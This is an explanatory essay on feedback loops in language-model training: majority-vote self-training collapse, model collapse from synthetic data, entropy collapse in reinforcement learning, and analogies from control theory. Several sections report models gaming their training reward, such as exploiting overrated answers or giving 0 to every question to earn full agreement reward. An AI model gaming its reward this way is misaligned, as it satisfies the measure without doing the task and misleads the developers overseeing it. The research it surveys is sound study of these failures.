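In all of these experiments, the policy affected which answers were labelled but could not influence the source of the labels. (Persuasive answers may also mislead human raters, which would add another feedback loop.) The policy's effect on which answers are labelled can be useful, because a policy that exploits an overrated kind of answer produces many examples of it, and accurate labels on those examples reveal the judge's mistake. Wolf and colleagues' results are consistent with this kind of correction.

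Retraining works less well for underrated answers. Suppose a reward model gives long answers 8 points and short ones 4, when they deserve 5 and 7. The policy writes long answers, raters judge them, and retraining lowers their score to 5. That is still higher than 4, so the policy keeps writing long answers, and nobody learns that short ones are better. The hospital's records had the same kind of gap for patients who never received ECMO.

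Pairwise comparisons make the gap wider. Comparing two long answers shows which is better, but not whether long answers are better than short ones. This also explains the slow recovery in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. Once nearly every new answer contained "AI", the word appeared in both the winner and the loser, so new comparisons stopped rewarding it but did not penalise it either. By the fifth round, the share of pairs with the word in both answers had risen from 3 to 65 per cent, while the share with it only in the winner had fallen from 41 to 17 per cent.

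Judging from the batch sizes, about four-fifths of those remaining lopsided pairs came from the first round. Keeping old data therefore preserved the original bias, much as keeping old police records preserved an imbalance between districts. The old data helped Wolf and colleagues because it came from a starting model without a planted correlation and included kinds of answer that the optimised policy had stopped writing. Neither keeping nor discarding old comparisons is always safe. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the missing evidence was good answers without the word and bad answers with it, and a policy trained to produce the opposite combinations would rarely supply either.

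## What happens when a model learns from its own output?

In iterated RLHF, the policy influences which answers people compare, but the labels still come from an outside judge. Two cheaper methods use no outside judge. One rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and the other trains a new model on text and images that earlier models produced. Both can help at first but can also destroy the information that made them useful.

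### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Training with a verifier requires a correct answer to every question, and correct answers become difficult to obtain as questions get harder. Majority-vote training uses the model's own answers instead. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which the model writes 16 answers to a question and the most common final answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. This signal is not independent of the model, because the model produces both the answers and the label used to grade them.

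Other self-assigned rewards measure the model's confidence. When the model predicts the next piece of text, self-certainty measures how far its probabilities are from being spread evenly over all options. Entropy minimisation rewards the model for concentrating probability on fewer options.

Training a model on its own majority-vote answers can make it more accurate. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 80 of them it gives the right answer 62 per cent of the time, and on the other 20 it does so 38 per cent of the time, so a single answer is right about 57 per cent of the time. Majority-vote training pushes the model towards its more common answer to each question until it gives that answer every time. Its accuracy rises to 80 per cent without anyone supplying a correct answer, but it now gets the other 20 questions wrong every time.

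Researchers call this process sharpening. Sharpening alone would leave accuracy at 80 per cent, but in experiments accuracy often rises and then falls far below its peak. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting produced lasting gains only in models specialised in mathematics. Llama 3.2, a general model with 3 billion parameters, got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose. Training with self-certainty eventually caused performance to collapse in every setting they tried.

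The paper's clearest example is Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. Voting helped it at first, but its performance collapsed after about 500 training steps. By step 846, its final answer was 0 regardless of the question. In one of the paper's two sample responses, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Every response in the group gave 0 as its final answer, so all of them earned the full reward.

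A model can easily guarantee agreement by giving the same answer to every question. This behaviour is hard to escape because, in group-relative training, equal rewards give every answer an advantage of zero, so the reward no longer distinguishes between answers or changes the model. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues reported models that gave one answer to every problem, as Ding recounts in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026).

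In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and found that the share of correct labels also fell steadily before performance dropped sharply. When they removed the questions with wrong labels from training, performance remained stable. This is good evidence that wrong labels drive the collapse, although removing them this way requires the correct answers that voting is supposed to replace.

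### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

He, Zuo and colleagues studied unsupervised reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). Training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, but with 512 or more the models consistently learned to raise their reward without becoming more accurate. Sharpening can't explain this difference, because it acts on each problem separately. Ding proposes that problems affect one another through the model's shared parameters.

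In Ding's model, every problem has two possible answers, + and −. The policy answers + with probability p = σ(z), where σ is the function from the reward-model formula and z is a number that training adjusts. The policy gives three answers to each problem and earns a reward for each one that matches the majority. On average, this changes z at a rate proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This formula, called the drift, comes from counting the possible votes. All three answers are + with probability p³, and under the simplest learning rule this raises z by an amount proportional to 1 − p. All three are − with probability (1 − p)³, which lowers z by an amount proportional to p. The effects of two-to-one votes cancel on average. That leaves p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p, which simplifies to F.

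The drift is zero when p is one-half, positive above that and negative below it, so on each problem the policy moves towards its current majority answer. The drift is strongest at about p = 0.79, where F is roughly 0.096, and fades as the policy becomes certain.

Now suppose that there are N problems and that problem i has

z_i = u_i + λv.

The number u_i affects only that problem, while v affects all of them. In a language model, v might represent a general preference for short answers or for a particular number. The coupling λ measures how strongly v affects each problem.

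If half the problems lean towards + and half lean equally towards −, their effects on v cancel. But random sampling still shifts v slightly, say towards +. This makes the policy slightly more confident on problems that lean towards + and slightly less confident on the others. As long as p is between about 0.21 and 0.79, greater confidence means a stronger drift. The problems leaning towards + therefore have more influence on v and push it further towards +, so the loop gain for the shared shift is above 1.

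Once the policy is confident about most problems, further confidence weakens the drift, the gain falls below 1, and the shared shift shrinks. Whether the model collapses depends on how far the shift has grown by then. Each u_i receives only 1/N of the training, while v learns from every problem, so a larger set of problems keeps the policy undecided for longer and gives the shift more time to grow.

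Write a for the initial confidence, meaning the size of z at the start, F(a) for the drift at that point, F* for the maximum drift and δ for the size of the initial shift. By the end of the undecided period, the shift has grown by a factor of

(F*/F(a))^(λ²N).

Setting this equal to 1/δ gives the critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)]).

With an initial confidence of 0.5 (which corresponds to p of about 0.62), a coupling of 0.2 and an initial shift of 0.01, the drift starts at about 0.058, the logarithm in the denominator is about 0.514, and the critical number is about 224 problems. The shift grows 100-fold with 224 problems but only tenfold with 112, which is too little to overturn many answers. With 448 it would grow 10,000-fold if nothing stopped it first.

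The formula gives only a rough threshold, because it omits a constant and the real initial shift depends on the noise in training. In Ding's simulations with the same confidence and coupling, the critical number was about 100. The formula predicted changes in the threshold more accurately. Reducing the coupling from 0.28 to 0.035 raised the critical number from 60 to 5,750, close to the predicted dependence on 1/λ². In runs that collapsed, the reward rose to 0.999 and accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent. When the initial confidence was high enough for the drift to be past its peak, the answer to every problem stayed the same, even in runs ten times as long.

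### Testing the theory on a small network

Ding also tested the theory on small Transformers, the type of network used in most language models. Each input had six digits, and the network had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. The networks trained briefly with correct labels, then with majority votes alone. When one network collapsed, it gave every input the same answer, so its accuracy fell from 82 to 50 per cent. None of that network's six runs with 16 problems collapsed, but all of its runs with 512 or more did.

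To test whether a shared direction caused the collapse, Ding modified the network to process each input twice, with the two halves swapped the second time, and subtract one result from the other. The subtraction cancels any push that affects both results equally. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed, but 335 of 336 did when Ding added a strong shared push back. This is convincing evidence that a shared direction caused the collapse in these networks.

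The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Predictions based on measurements of the untrained problems and initial network were right in 71 per cent of cases, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73 per cent. The predictions did rank the risks fairly well. The theory treats the coupling between problems as fixed, but in some networks it changed considerably during training. The most striking miss was a network that should have been almost completely safe but collapsed in 17 of its 42 runs. Its coupling changed much less, so that change does not explain the miss, and Ding did not establish why the network collapsed.

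Ding also tried a remedy that worked in the simple model, adding a reward for keeping + and − equally common across the problems. In the network, with a large enough reward, none of 24 runs settled on a single answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had settled on a different arbitrary rule that happened to produce balanced answers. A monitor that checked only for one dominant answer would have missed this failure. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the theory remains only a plausible explanation of He and colleagues' results.

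### How wrong votes can produce useful updates

Majority-vote training can sometimes turn a model's wrong majority answer into a right one, which sharpening one problem at a time can't do. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, looked at problems outside the training set on which a model's majority answer was wrong. After training, the majority answer became correct about three times as often as it would through resampling alone, so something the model learned from other problems must have helped.

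Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the whole batch of questions behind each update. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's response to it, and the rest came from the other questions. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question, and the effect of the errors depends on how they combine across the batch.

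A hundred errors of equal size add up to only about ten times a single error if their directions are unrelated, but to a hundred times if they all point the same way. The useful parts of the gradients share a direction, so in a large enough batch they can outweigh many unrelated errors.

The measurements support this account. In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the majority-vote update matched the correct-label update about as closely as two correct-label updates from different questions matched each other. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still moved the model towards the correct answer on 82 per cent of them.

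Randomly reversing up to 30 per cent of the correct rewards left the average direction of the update unchanged, although at 30 per cent the update would shrink to 40 per cent of its original size. When the same share was reversed by a rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the update lost its original direction. The error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can safely learn from votes.

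This agrees with Ding's account, because in both the dangerous errors push many questions in the same direction. But Wilson and colleagues compared individual updates, and small differences can accumulate over a full training run. Training on correct labels still ended with better results. Their results could be consistent with the collapses if wrong votes are mostly unrelated early in training and become more alike as the model's answers converge. A batch that looks safe at the start would then be a poor guide to the later risk.

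### Adding correct answers and proofs

Wang and colleagues tried adding some correct answers from outside the model. Their method, CARE, obtains these for 20 per cent of the questions. A small classifier first estimates whether each majority vote is right. CARE keeps the votes rated most likely to be right, and gives them less weight when the estimate is uncertain. A second classifier then estimates which of the remaining questions would have their rewards changed most by a correct answer. CARE obtains answers to those questions and drops the rest from that round of training.

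The average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, were:

| Model | Before training | Votes only | Votes, with correct answers for a random 20% | CARE | Correct answers for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

CARE closed between 55 and 88 per cent of the gap between voting and full supervision. Providing correct answers for a randomly chosen 20 per cent of questions gave almost no benefit. In the linear model of loop gain, replacing a fifth of the signal with correct information stops errors from growing only if the gain is below 1.25, so a small random sample may be too little. Models trained only on the randomly chosen questions with correct answers did better than models that also used votes on the rest, so much of CARE's advantage may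 come from discarding bad votes.

A proof checker can supply outside evidence without anyone writing down the answers. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the model's votes select a candidate answer. Software then translates the question and the candidate into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If the proof succeeds, answers that match the candidate earn the reward.

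A failed proof is harder to interpret because the answer may be wrong, or the software may have mistranslated the question or failed to find a proof. Chen and colleagues therefore slightly penalise the majority answer and distribute rewards among the others according to their popularity. The rewards still differ between answers, so the model can learn from them without reinforcing an unverified majority.

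On nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code and general tasks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.9 per cent with this method, the same as when trained on correct answers and 2.5 points higher than with votes alone. On two smaller models, it also came within half a point of training on correct answers. The method relies on the answers that the system accepts, and about 15 per cent of these were wrong. It also works only on questions that software can translate into a form it can prove.

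Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer when the proof failed. This version averaged 34.2 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 41.4 per cent for plain voting. They argue that it speeds up collapse by reinforcing unverified answers. But as they define the rewards, this version rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds, which is the same as plain voting. The difference may therefore come from chance variation between training runs or from details of the implementation.

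Outside evidence can also help before reinforcement learning begins. Rahman and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 extra training on about 52 billion pieces of mathematical text, then on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved the model, but it did not when the mathematical text was the same and the examples contained only final solutions. The reasoning examples also made the model's working support its answers more often. A better starting model casts more correct votes, but this experiment doesn't show that its votes would stay correct indefinitely.

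### When one model's output trains the next

In the second loop, model collapse, generations of models gradually lose information because each learns from data that earlier models produced. This loop requires no reward or vote. Ding describes it as related to the collapse of self-rewarded training but distinct from it, because model collapse happens across successive models.

Random sampling alone can cause this degradation. Suppose a topic accounts for 1 in 1,000 examples. A sample of 500 examples will miss it about 61 per cent of the time. If it does, a model that copies the frequencies in its sample will never produce that topic, and a later model trained only on its output can't recover it. Neural networks don't copy frequencies exactly, so they may produce some examples they haven't seen, but rare material is still the easiest to lose.

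A normal distribution, also called a Gaussian, shows the loss more precisely. Take 100 samples, calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define a new normal distribution. Draw 100 samples from that distribution, fit another one and repeat. The samples in each generation are on average slightly closer to their own mean than to the mean of the distribution that produced them. If the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean, each fit therefore loses an expected 1 per cent of it. After 100 generations, the expected variance is

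0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent of the original.

Most runs lose more than this, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average. The median variance is only about 13 per cent of the original. Statisticians often divide by 99 instead of 100 to correct the downward bias, which keeps the expected variance constant. The median still falls to about 36 per cent after 100 generations, because random errors multiply. Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 samples per generation and no correction, the expected variance after 100 generations would still be 99 per cent of the original.

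Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. The errors they identified come from sampling, from models that can't represent the true distribution, and from training procedures that don't find the best fit. As models collapse, they first lose rare cases. Later, their output may vary little and bear little resemblance to the original data.

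Their language experiment used OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new data set, trained the next model on that, and so on. In one example, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance deteriorated much less when each generation kept 10 per cent of the original data. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it used a very small model and replaced most or all of the real text each time, whereas developers can keep their old data.

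Image generators have the same weakness. Alemohammad and colleagues studied several versions of the loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023). Without enough new real images in each generation, either the quality or the variety of the output declined. Keeping a fixed set of real images only delayed the decline. Selecting the best-looking generated images helped preserve quality but made variety fall faster. People make a similar selection when they publish only the generated images they like.

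### Replacing data or accumulating it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues challenged the assumption that newly generated data replaces earlier data. They compared models trained only on the latest generated data with models trained on the original data and everything generated since. They ran this comparison on language models, using short stories, and on generators of images and molecular structures. The models got progressively worse when the data was replaced, but not when it accumulated.

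They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let E be the error of the first model, which trains on real data. If each new data set replaces the last, the error after n generations is n × E. If all the data accumulate, the error never exceeds

(π²/6) × E ≈ 1.64 × E.

Under replacement, each model retains all of the previous model's error and adds a new error of the same average size. This is the earlier linear model with a gain of 1, so the damage grows at a constant rate. With accumulation, the jth batch makes up 1/j of the data, so its new error has a weight of 1/j and contributes to the squared error in proportion to 1/j². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the squared error stays bounded however many batches are added.

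The same sum appears in the Gaussian example. If each generation adds 100 samples to the pool and the next model fits the whole pool, the expected variance after 100 generations is about 98 per cent of the original, compared with 37 per cent under replacement. Most of the variance survives, even though the real data become a tiny share of the pool, because the first fits use mostly real data and later fits change the pool less and less.

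New real data can also stabilise a loop that discards its old data. Suppose each generation still has only 100 samples, but ten of them are newly drawn from the original distribution. The expected variance then settles at about 95 per cent of its original value, because the new samples keep pulling the model back towards the original distribution. Reusing the same ten real samples each time would be less effective, because any peculiarities of that small sample would affect every generation.

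Accumulating data makes training more demanding with every generation, because the data set keeps growing. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues considered developers who keep everything but can train each model on only a fixed amount, drawn at random from the accumulated pool. Performance declined more than with full accumulation, but it eventually levelled off in their experiments. Keeping old data therefore helps even if no single model can use all of it.

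### A dispute about what counts as collapse

Even a bounded error can stop a model from improving as its data set grows. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analysed regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data, and found that this can happen when only 1 per cent of the data are synthetic, if those data are systematically wrong. Adding data reduces random error but doesn't remove an error that the synthetic examples repeat.

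This does not contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who studied whether error grows without limit over generations, while this result concerns whether synthetic data leave a model worse than it could have been. An error of 1.64 × E is bounded, but a model trained on the same amount of purely real data would have a much lower error. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argued in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) that researchers were using eight different definitions of model collapse. They considered the most catastrophic predictions unlikely because these depend on conditions, such as discarding all real data, that don't match how developers train models.

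Evidence from larger experiments is mixed. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Models with large data budgets reached the same performance five to ten times faster when a third of their training data was web text rephrased by another model than when they trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained on rephrased text showed no sign of collapse at the sizes tested. Training on textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch produced patterns closer to what theories of model collapse predict.

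The difference makes sense, because rephrasing preserves information from a human source, while text written from scratch relies more heavily on what the generating model learned in training. But these experiments covered only one generation of synthetic data, so while they are strong evidence that synthetic text can be useful, they are much weaker evidence about the effects of repeating the loop for many generations.

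Researchers in 2025 and 2026 therefore have good reason to reject the claim that using synthetic data inevitably leads to collapse. They still don't know how much rare knowledge and variety models will lose as the web fills with generated text. Average performance is a poor guide to this loss, since a model can get better at common tasks while losing the ability to do unusual ones.

The web accumulates text, which favours the milder outcome, but the mathematical guarantee assumes that the original data stay in the pool and that each generation adds a similar amount. If every generation produced ten times as much text as the one before, the newest batch would always make up about 90 per cent of the pool, and training on the pool would be close to replacing the old data each time. People may also contribute less new writing as they turn to chatbots. Developers can give more weight to human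 text if they can identify it. Text from before chatbots became common is an obvious choice, but it doesn't cover later events.

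## Why can improvement use up the differences that learning needs?

Majority votes mislead a model when the majority is wrong. A verifier avoids that problem in mathematics and code, but even an accurate signal can stop distinguishing between a model's answers. Equal rewards cancel out in group-relative training, so the policy stops learning from a question once it answers correctly every time. It also learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong.

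If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, a group of eight is unanimous with probability

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

The chance that all eight answers in a group get the same reward is 0.8 per cent at a success rate of 50 per cent, 43 per cent at 90 per cent and 92 per cent at 99 per cent. Success rates of 10 and 1 per cent give the same results as 90 and 99 per cent. At 99 per cent, the policy must generate about 104 answers, on average, to get one group of eight with different rewards. Larger groups are less likely to have identical rewards but take longer to generate. At a success rate of 10 per cent, *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that groups of 16 are entirely wrong 18.5 per cent of the time. The figure for groups of eight is 43 per cent.

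Two policies with the same average success rate can produce very different shares of unanimous groups. If a policy has a 50 per cent chance of success on every question, almost every group is mixed. If it has a 99 per cent chance on half the questions and a 1 per cent chance on the rest, its average is still 50 per cent, but 92 per cent of its groups are unanimous.

### How much training produces no signal

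Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, measured how often rewards failed to differ in an ordinary training run on competition mathematics, with eight answers per group. The rewards did not differ in 58.8 per cent of 16,882 recorded steps. The share rose from 53.6 per cent early in training to 61.8 per cent late in training, so most of the problem was there from the start and improvement added about eight percentage points. The problem can be worse when a model has trained too long on example answers before reinforcement learning begins. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of groups gave no gradient at the worst point of training.

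A unanimous group may still change the policy if training includes a divergence penalty, because the penalty then dominates the update and pulls the policy back towards its starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found this in training on 190 problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts.

Missing signal doesn't explain every failure to learn. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined 156 questions on which a policy improved slowly. These questions produced an average of 2.1 mixed groups per training run, compared with 3.1 for questions that the policy learned normally. But all of them produced some mixed groups over five runs, and 35 produced at least as many as the average normal question, so something else must have held those 35 back.

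The reward curve is a poor guide to whether a model still has the differences it needs to learn. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, describes one that earned a reward of exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard. Another run, with a 32-billion-parameter model, showed zero reward on 70 per cent of steps. Verma nearly stopped it, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps. Verma recommends recording the share of groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and counting the two kinds separately, because all-right groups call for harder questions and all-wrong groups call for easier ones.

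### How rewarded choices crowd out the rest

A policy can also lose the variety in its answers, which researchers measure by entropy. For a choice between two words, with probabilities p and 1 − p, entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

For a choice between two words, entropy is 0.69 when the words are equally likely, 0.06 when one has a probability of 99 per cent, and zero when the policy always makes the same choice. For a language model, researchers usually average the entropy over every piece of text the model writes.

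Training raises or lowers entropy depending on which choices it rewards. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, distinguish four cases.

| Result | The choice was likely | The choice was unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Likely choices appear most often in the samples, and a good starting model tends to be right where it is confident, so the top-left case (likely and right) usually dominates. Hao and colleagues found that entropy collapsed quickly when they trained only on right answers and stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones.

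Even correcting a mistake eventually lowers a policy's entropy. Suppose a policy chooses between two steps and picks the wrong one 80 per cent of the time. As training makes the right step more likely, entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.69, when the two steps are equally likely, and then falls towards zero.

This is a feedback loop, because the policy generates the samples that train it. As entropy falls, the answers become more alike, their rewards differ less often, and unusual approaches stop appearing, so training can't reward them. The loop gradually slows down. Group-relative training gives each question a weight of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, according to a formula that *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier work. The weight is 0.5 at a success rate of 50 per cent and about 0.1 at 99 per cent. A policy that is nearly always right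 therefore changes little, which does no harm by itself, but a policy that has become certain of a wrong answer also stops changing.

### Does better performance have to cost entropy?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a simple relation between entropy H and test performance R:

R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. Performance rises as entropy falls, and when entropy runs out it reaches a ceiling of b − a. According to a June 2025 blog summary of the paper, the experiments covered 11 models from four families. In the first 200 training steps, about a twelfth of the total, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual gains. Those two figures fit the formula if entropy starts at about 0.3. Constants estimated from the first 36 steps also predicted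 performance over the next 200 to within about 1 per cent.

That forecast is impressive, but it doesn't show that performance can improve only if entropy falls. Both curves move quickly at first and then flatten, so a formula could link them closely even if one did not cause the other. A better test is to hold entropy steady and see whether performance still improves.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (November 2025), Jin, Gao and colleagues measured the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model before training, then added a reward for variety whenever entropy dropped below that level. Entropy fell sharply at first, recovered, and then fluctuated around its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, kept rising and ended above that of the same model trained without the extra reward. The correlation between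 entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark.

This is one model, but one clear exception is enough to show that the trade-off isn't universal. The exception doesn't refute the original measurements, which Cui and colleagues made on training runs without entropy control. Their formula, including its ceiling, describes that kind of training.

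Variety matters most for what a policy has yet to learn. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues at Apple found in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that ordinary group-relative training removed nearly 90 per cent of a model's entropy. They then trained the model on a second task, switching from competition mathematics to AppWorld, a set of tool-using tasks, or the reverse. In both directions, the model with collapsed entropy did worse on the second task than models whose training had preserved entropy. The training methods also differed, so the comparison can't completely isolate the effect of entropy. In these experiments, models that lost entropy only in the final steps of training performed about as well as those that never lost it.

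Losing entropy can also make a model overconfident. Jin and colleagues found that training raised the probabilities the model gave to both its right and wrong answers, and narrowed the gap between them. The confidence of a model whose entropy has collapsed is therefore a weaker guide to which answers need checking.

### Too much variety can stop learning too

Training usually stops updating the probability of a choice once it has moved by a set amount, typically 20 per cent in either direction. A choice with a probability of 1 per cent can then rise only to about 1.2 per cent. DAPO, a widely used variant of group-relative training, raises the upper limit to 28 per cent and keeps the lower limit unchanged. This change, known as Clip-Higher, lets the probability of rare good choices rise further.

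A remedy for entropy collapse can also cause the opposite failure, entropy explosion. When Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DAPO, entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100, it stayed high and unstable while accuracy stopped improving. Much of the extra variety was not useful exploration. At the points where the model was least certain, formulaic words such as "so" and "let" replaced words such as "wait" and "perhaps".

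Their remedy changes the baseline that determines each answer's advantage. At the default setting, only the right answers in a group affect the policy if they make up 60 per cent of the group or less; otherwise, only the wrong ones do. As a result, about 80 per cent of answers have no effect. On AIME 2024, accuracy in a single attempt rose from 39.7 to 48.2 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at about 71 per cent. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but solved few new ones.

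### What the remedies cost

Developers can keep groups mixed, keep entropy up, or do both, but each method has a price.

| Remedy | What it does | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discard unanimous groups and sample again | Keeps every group in the batch informative | Needs many more answers when most questions are too easy or too hard |
| Graded rewards | Separate wrong answers by how nearly right they are | Give the policy more ways to score well without being right |
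| Clip-Higher | Lets rare good choices grow further | Can cause entropy explosion |
| KL-Cov | Restrains the few choices expected to reduce entropy most | Relies on a poor estimate of the change in entropy |
| Entropy bonus | Rewards variety directly | A large bonus makes entropy soar and a small one does nothing |
| One update per batch of fresh answers | Avoids reusing old answers, which speeds up collapse | Makes writing and training take turns, which slows large systems |

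Cui and colleagues developed KL-Cov and report its results in verl's *Recipe* (2025), their page in the training library's documentation. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, KL-Cov raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for Clip-Higher. The gain for a 7-billion-parameter model was only two points. Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between real changes in entropy and the estimate behind KL-Cov, so a crude estimate can evidently still support a useful remedy. They also warn against methods that give larger advantages to uncertain choices. These methods amplify any existing trend in entropy, so once it starts to fall, they make it fall faster.

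More precise arithmetic is an easier fix. Many training systems round the logarithms of probabilities to 16 bits before comparing the new policy with the old one. Petrenko and colleagues prove that a common form of this rounding inflates the computed ratio between the two on average, so the ratio for rare good choices reaches its upper limit too early. In one DAPO run, removing the rounding and switching to a more precise number format made entropy rise instead of fall. Some of the collapses in earlier papers may therefore have come from the software rather than the learning method.

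### Controllers that regulate too well

Control engineers met the same problem long before language models existed. An adaptive controller estimates how a machine responds while controlling it, and adjusts itself to match. This requires persistent excitation, meaning inputs that keep varying enough for the controller to estimate every unknown quantity. With one unknown, the sum of the squared inputs over any period of some fixed length must stay above a fixed positive number. Good control tends to break this condition by holding the machine still, as in Lippi's identifiability trap.

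Suppose a machine's deviation from its target grows by half at each step if nothing corrects it. The controller doesn't know this factor of 1.5, so it uses an estimate â and applies a correction of −â times the deviation. Then

next deviation = (1.5 − â) × present deviation.

The machine is stable as long as â lies between 0.5 and 2.5. When the estimate is good, the deviation soon vanishes and the measurements contain little except sensor noise. If the controller gives most weight to recent measurements, this noise can slowly push â away from 1.5 without any visible effect. But if â reaches 2.6, every correction overshoots. The deviation then changes direction and grows by 10 per cent at each step, so a deviation of 0.01 passes 1 after 49 steps. The controller can estimate the true factor again from swings that large, so â recovers, the machine settles, and the drift can start again.

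Brian Anderson, an Australian control theorist, analysed such outbreaks of oscillation, known as bursting, in *Adaptive Systems, Lack of Persistency of Excitation and Bursting Phenomena* (1985). In bursting, the oscillation itself supplies the information the system needs to correct its errors. A language model with collapsed entropy gets no such information. If it assigns all its probability to a wrong answer, it keeps giving that answer, and training on each unanimous group of answers leaves the probability unchanged.

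### Settling on a wrong belief

A learner that always picks whatever looks best can get stuck even when its measurements are free of noise and the world doesn't change. This is called incomplete learning. Suppose a shop knows that its old supplier delivers on time half the time. A new supplier is on time 60 per cent of the time, but the shop can only learn this by ordering. It stays with the new supplier until late deliveries outnumber punctual ones, then goes back to the old supplier for good.

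The chance that this eventually happens is two in three, so most such shops end up with the worse supplier. If the shop waits until late deliveries are five ahead, the chance falls to 13 per cent. Waiting for a larger lead lowers it further, but no fixed lead eliminates it. The shop's records are all accurate, but it stops collecting the ones that would change its mind, as happened with the reward model that underrated short answers.

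Stopping too early can be reasonable. Michael Rothschild, an American economist, showed in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974) that a shop which experiments with its prices in the most profitable way may still settle on the wrong price for ever. If profits today matter more than profits later, further experiments can cost more than they are expected to earn, so it may be rational to accept some risk of a permanent mistake rather than pay to keep the signal informative.

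### A perfect thermostat hides the effect of heating

Good regulation can mislead outside observers as well as the regulator. Suppose an unheated room is as cold as the air outside, and each unit of heating warms it by one degree. A perfect thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees by using 20 units when it is 0 degrees outside and 10 units when it is 10 degrees. In the records, heating varies a great deal but room temperature never changes, so anyone who compared the two would conclude that heating has no effect.

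A slightly imperfect thermostat is more misleading than a perfect one, because it can make heating appear to cool the room. Suppose it supplies only 95 per cent of the heating needed to keep a room at 20 degrees. When it is 0 degrees outside, the thermostat supplies 19 units of heating and the room reaches 19 degrees. When it is 10 degrees outside, it supplies 9.5 units and the room reaches 19.5 degrees. The room is therefore colder when the heating is higher. Recording the outdoor temperature wouldn't help, because the heating follows it exactly and no analysis can separate their effects. Switching the heating off at random times would separate them, but it would leave the room cold.

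The household can do without this knowledge while the thermostat works and the house stays the same, but needs it when something changes, for example when choosing a new boiler. Similarly, lost resolution is harmless if an optimiser has found the right answer and will never need another.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Benchmarks for AI systems lose resolution too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

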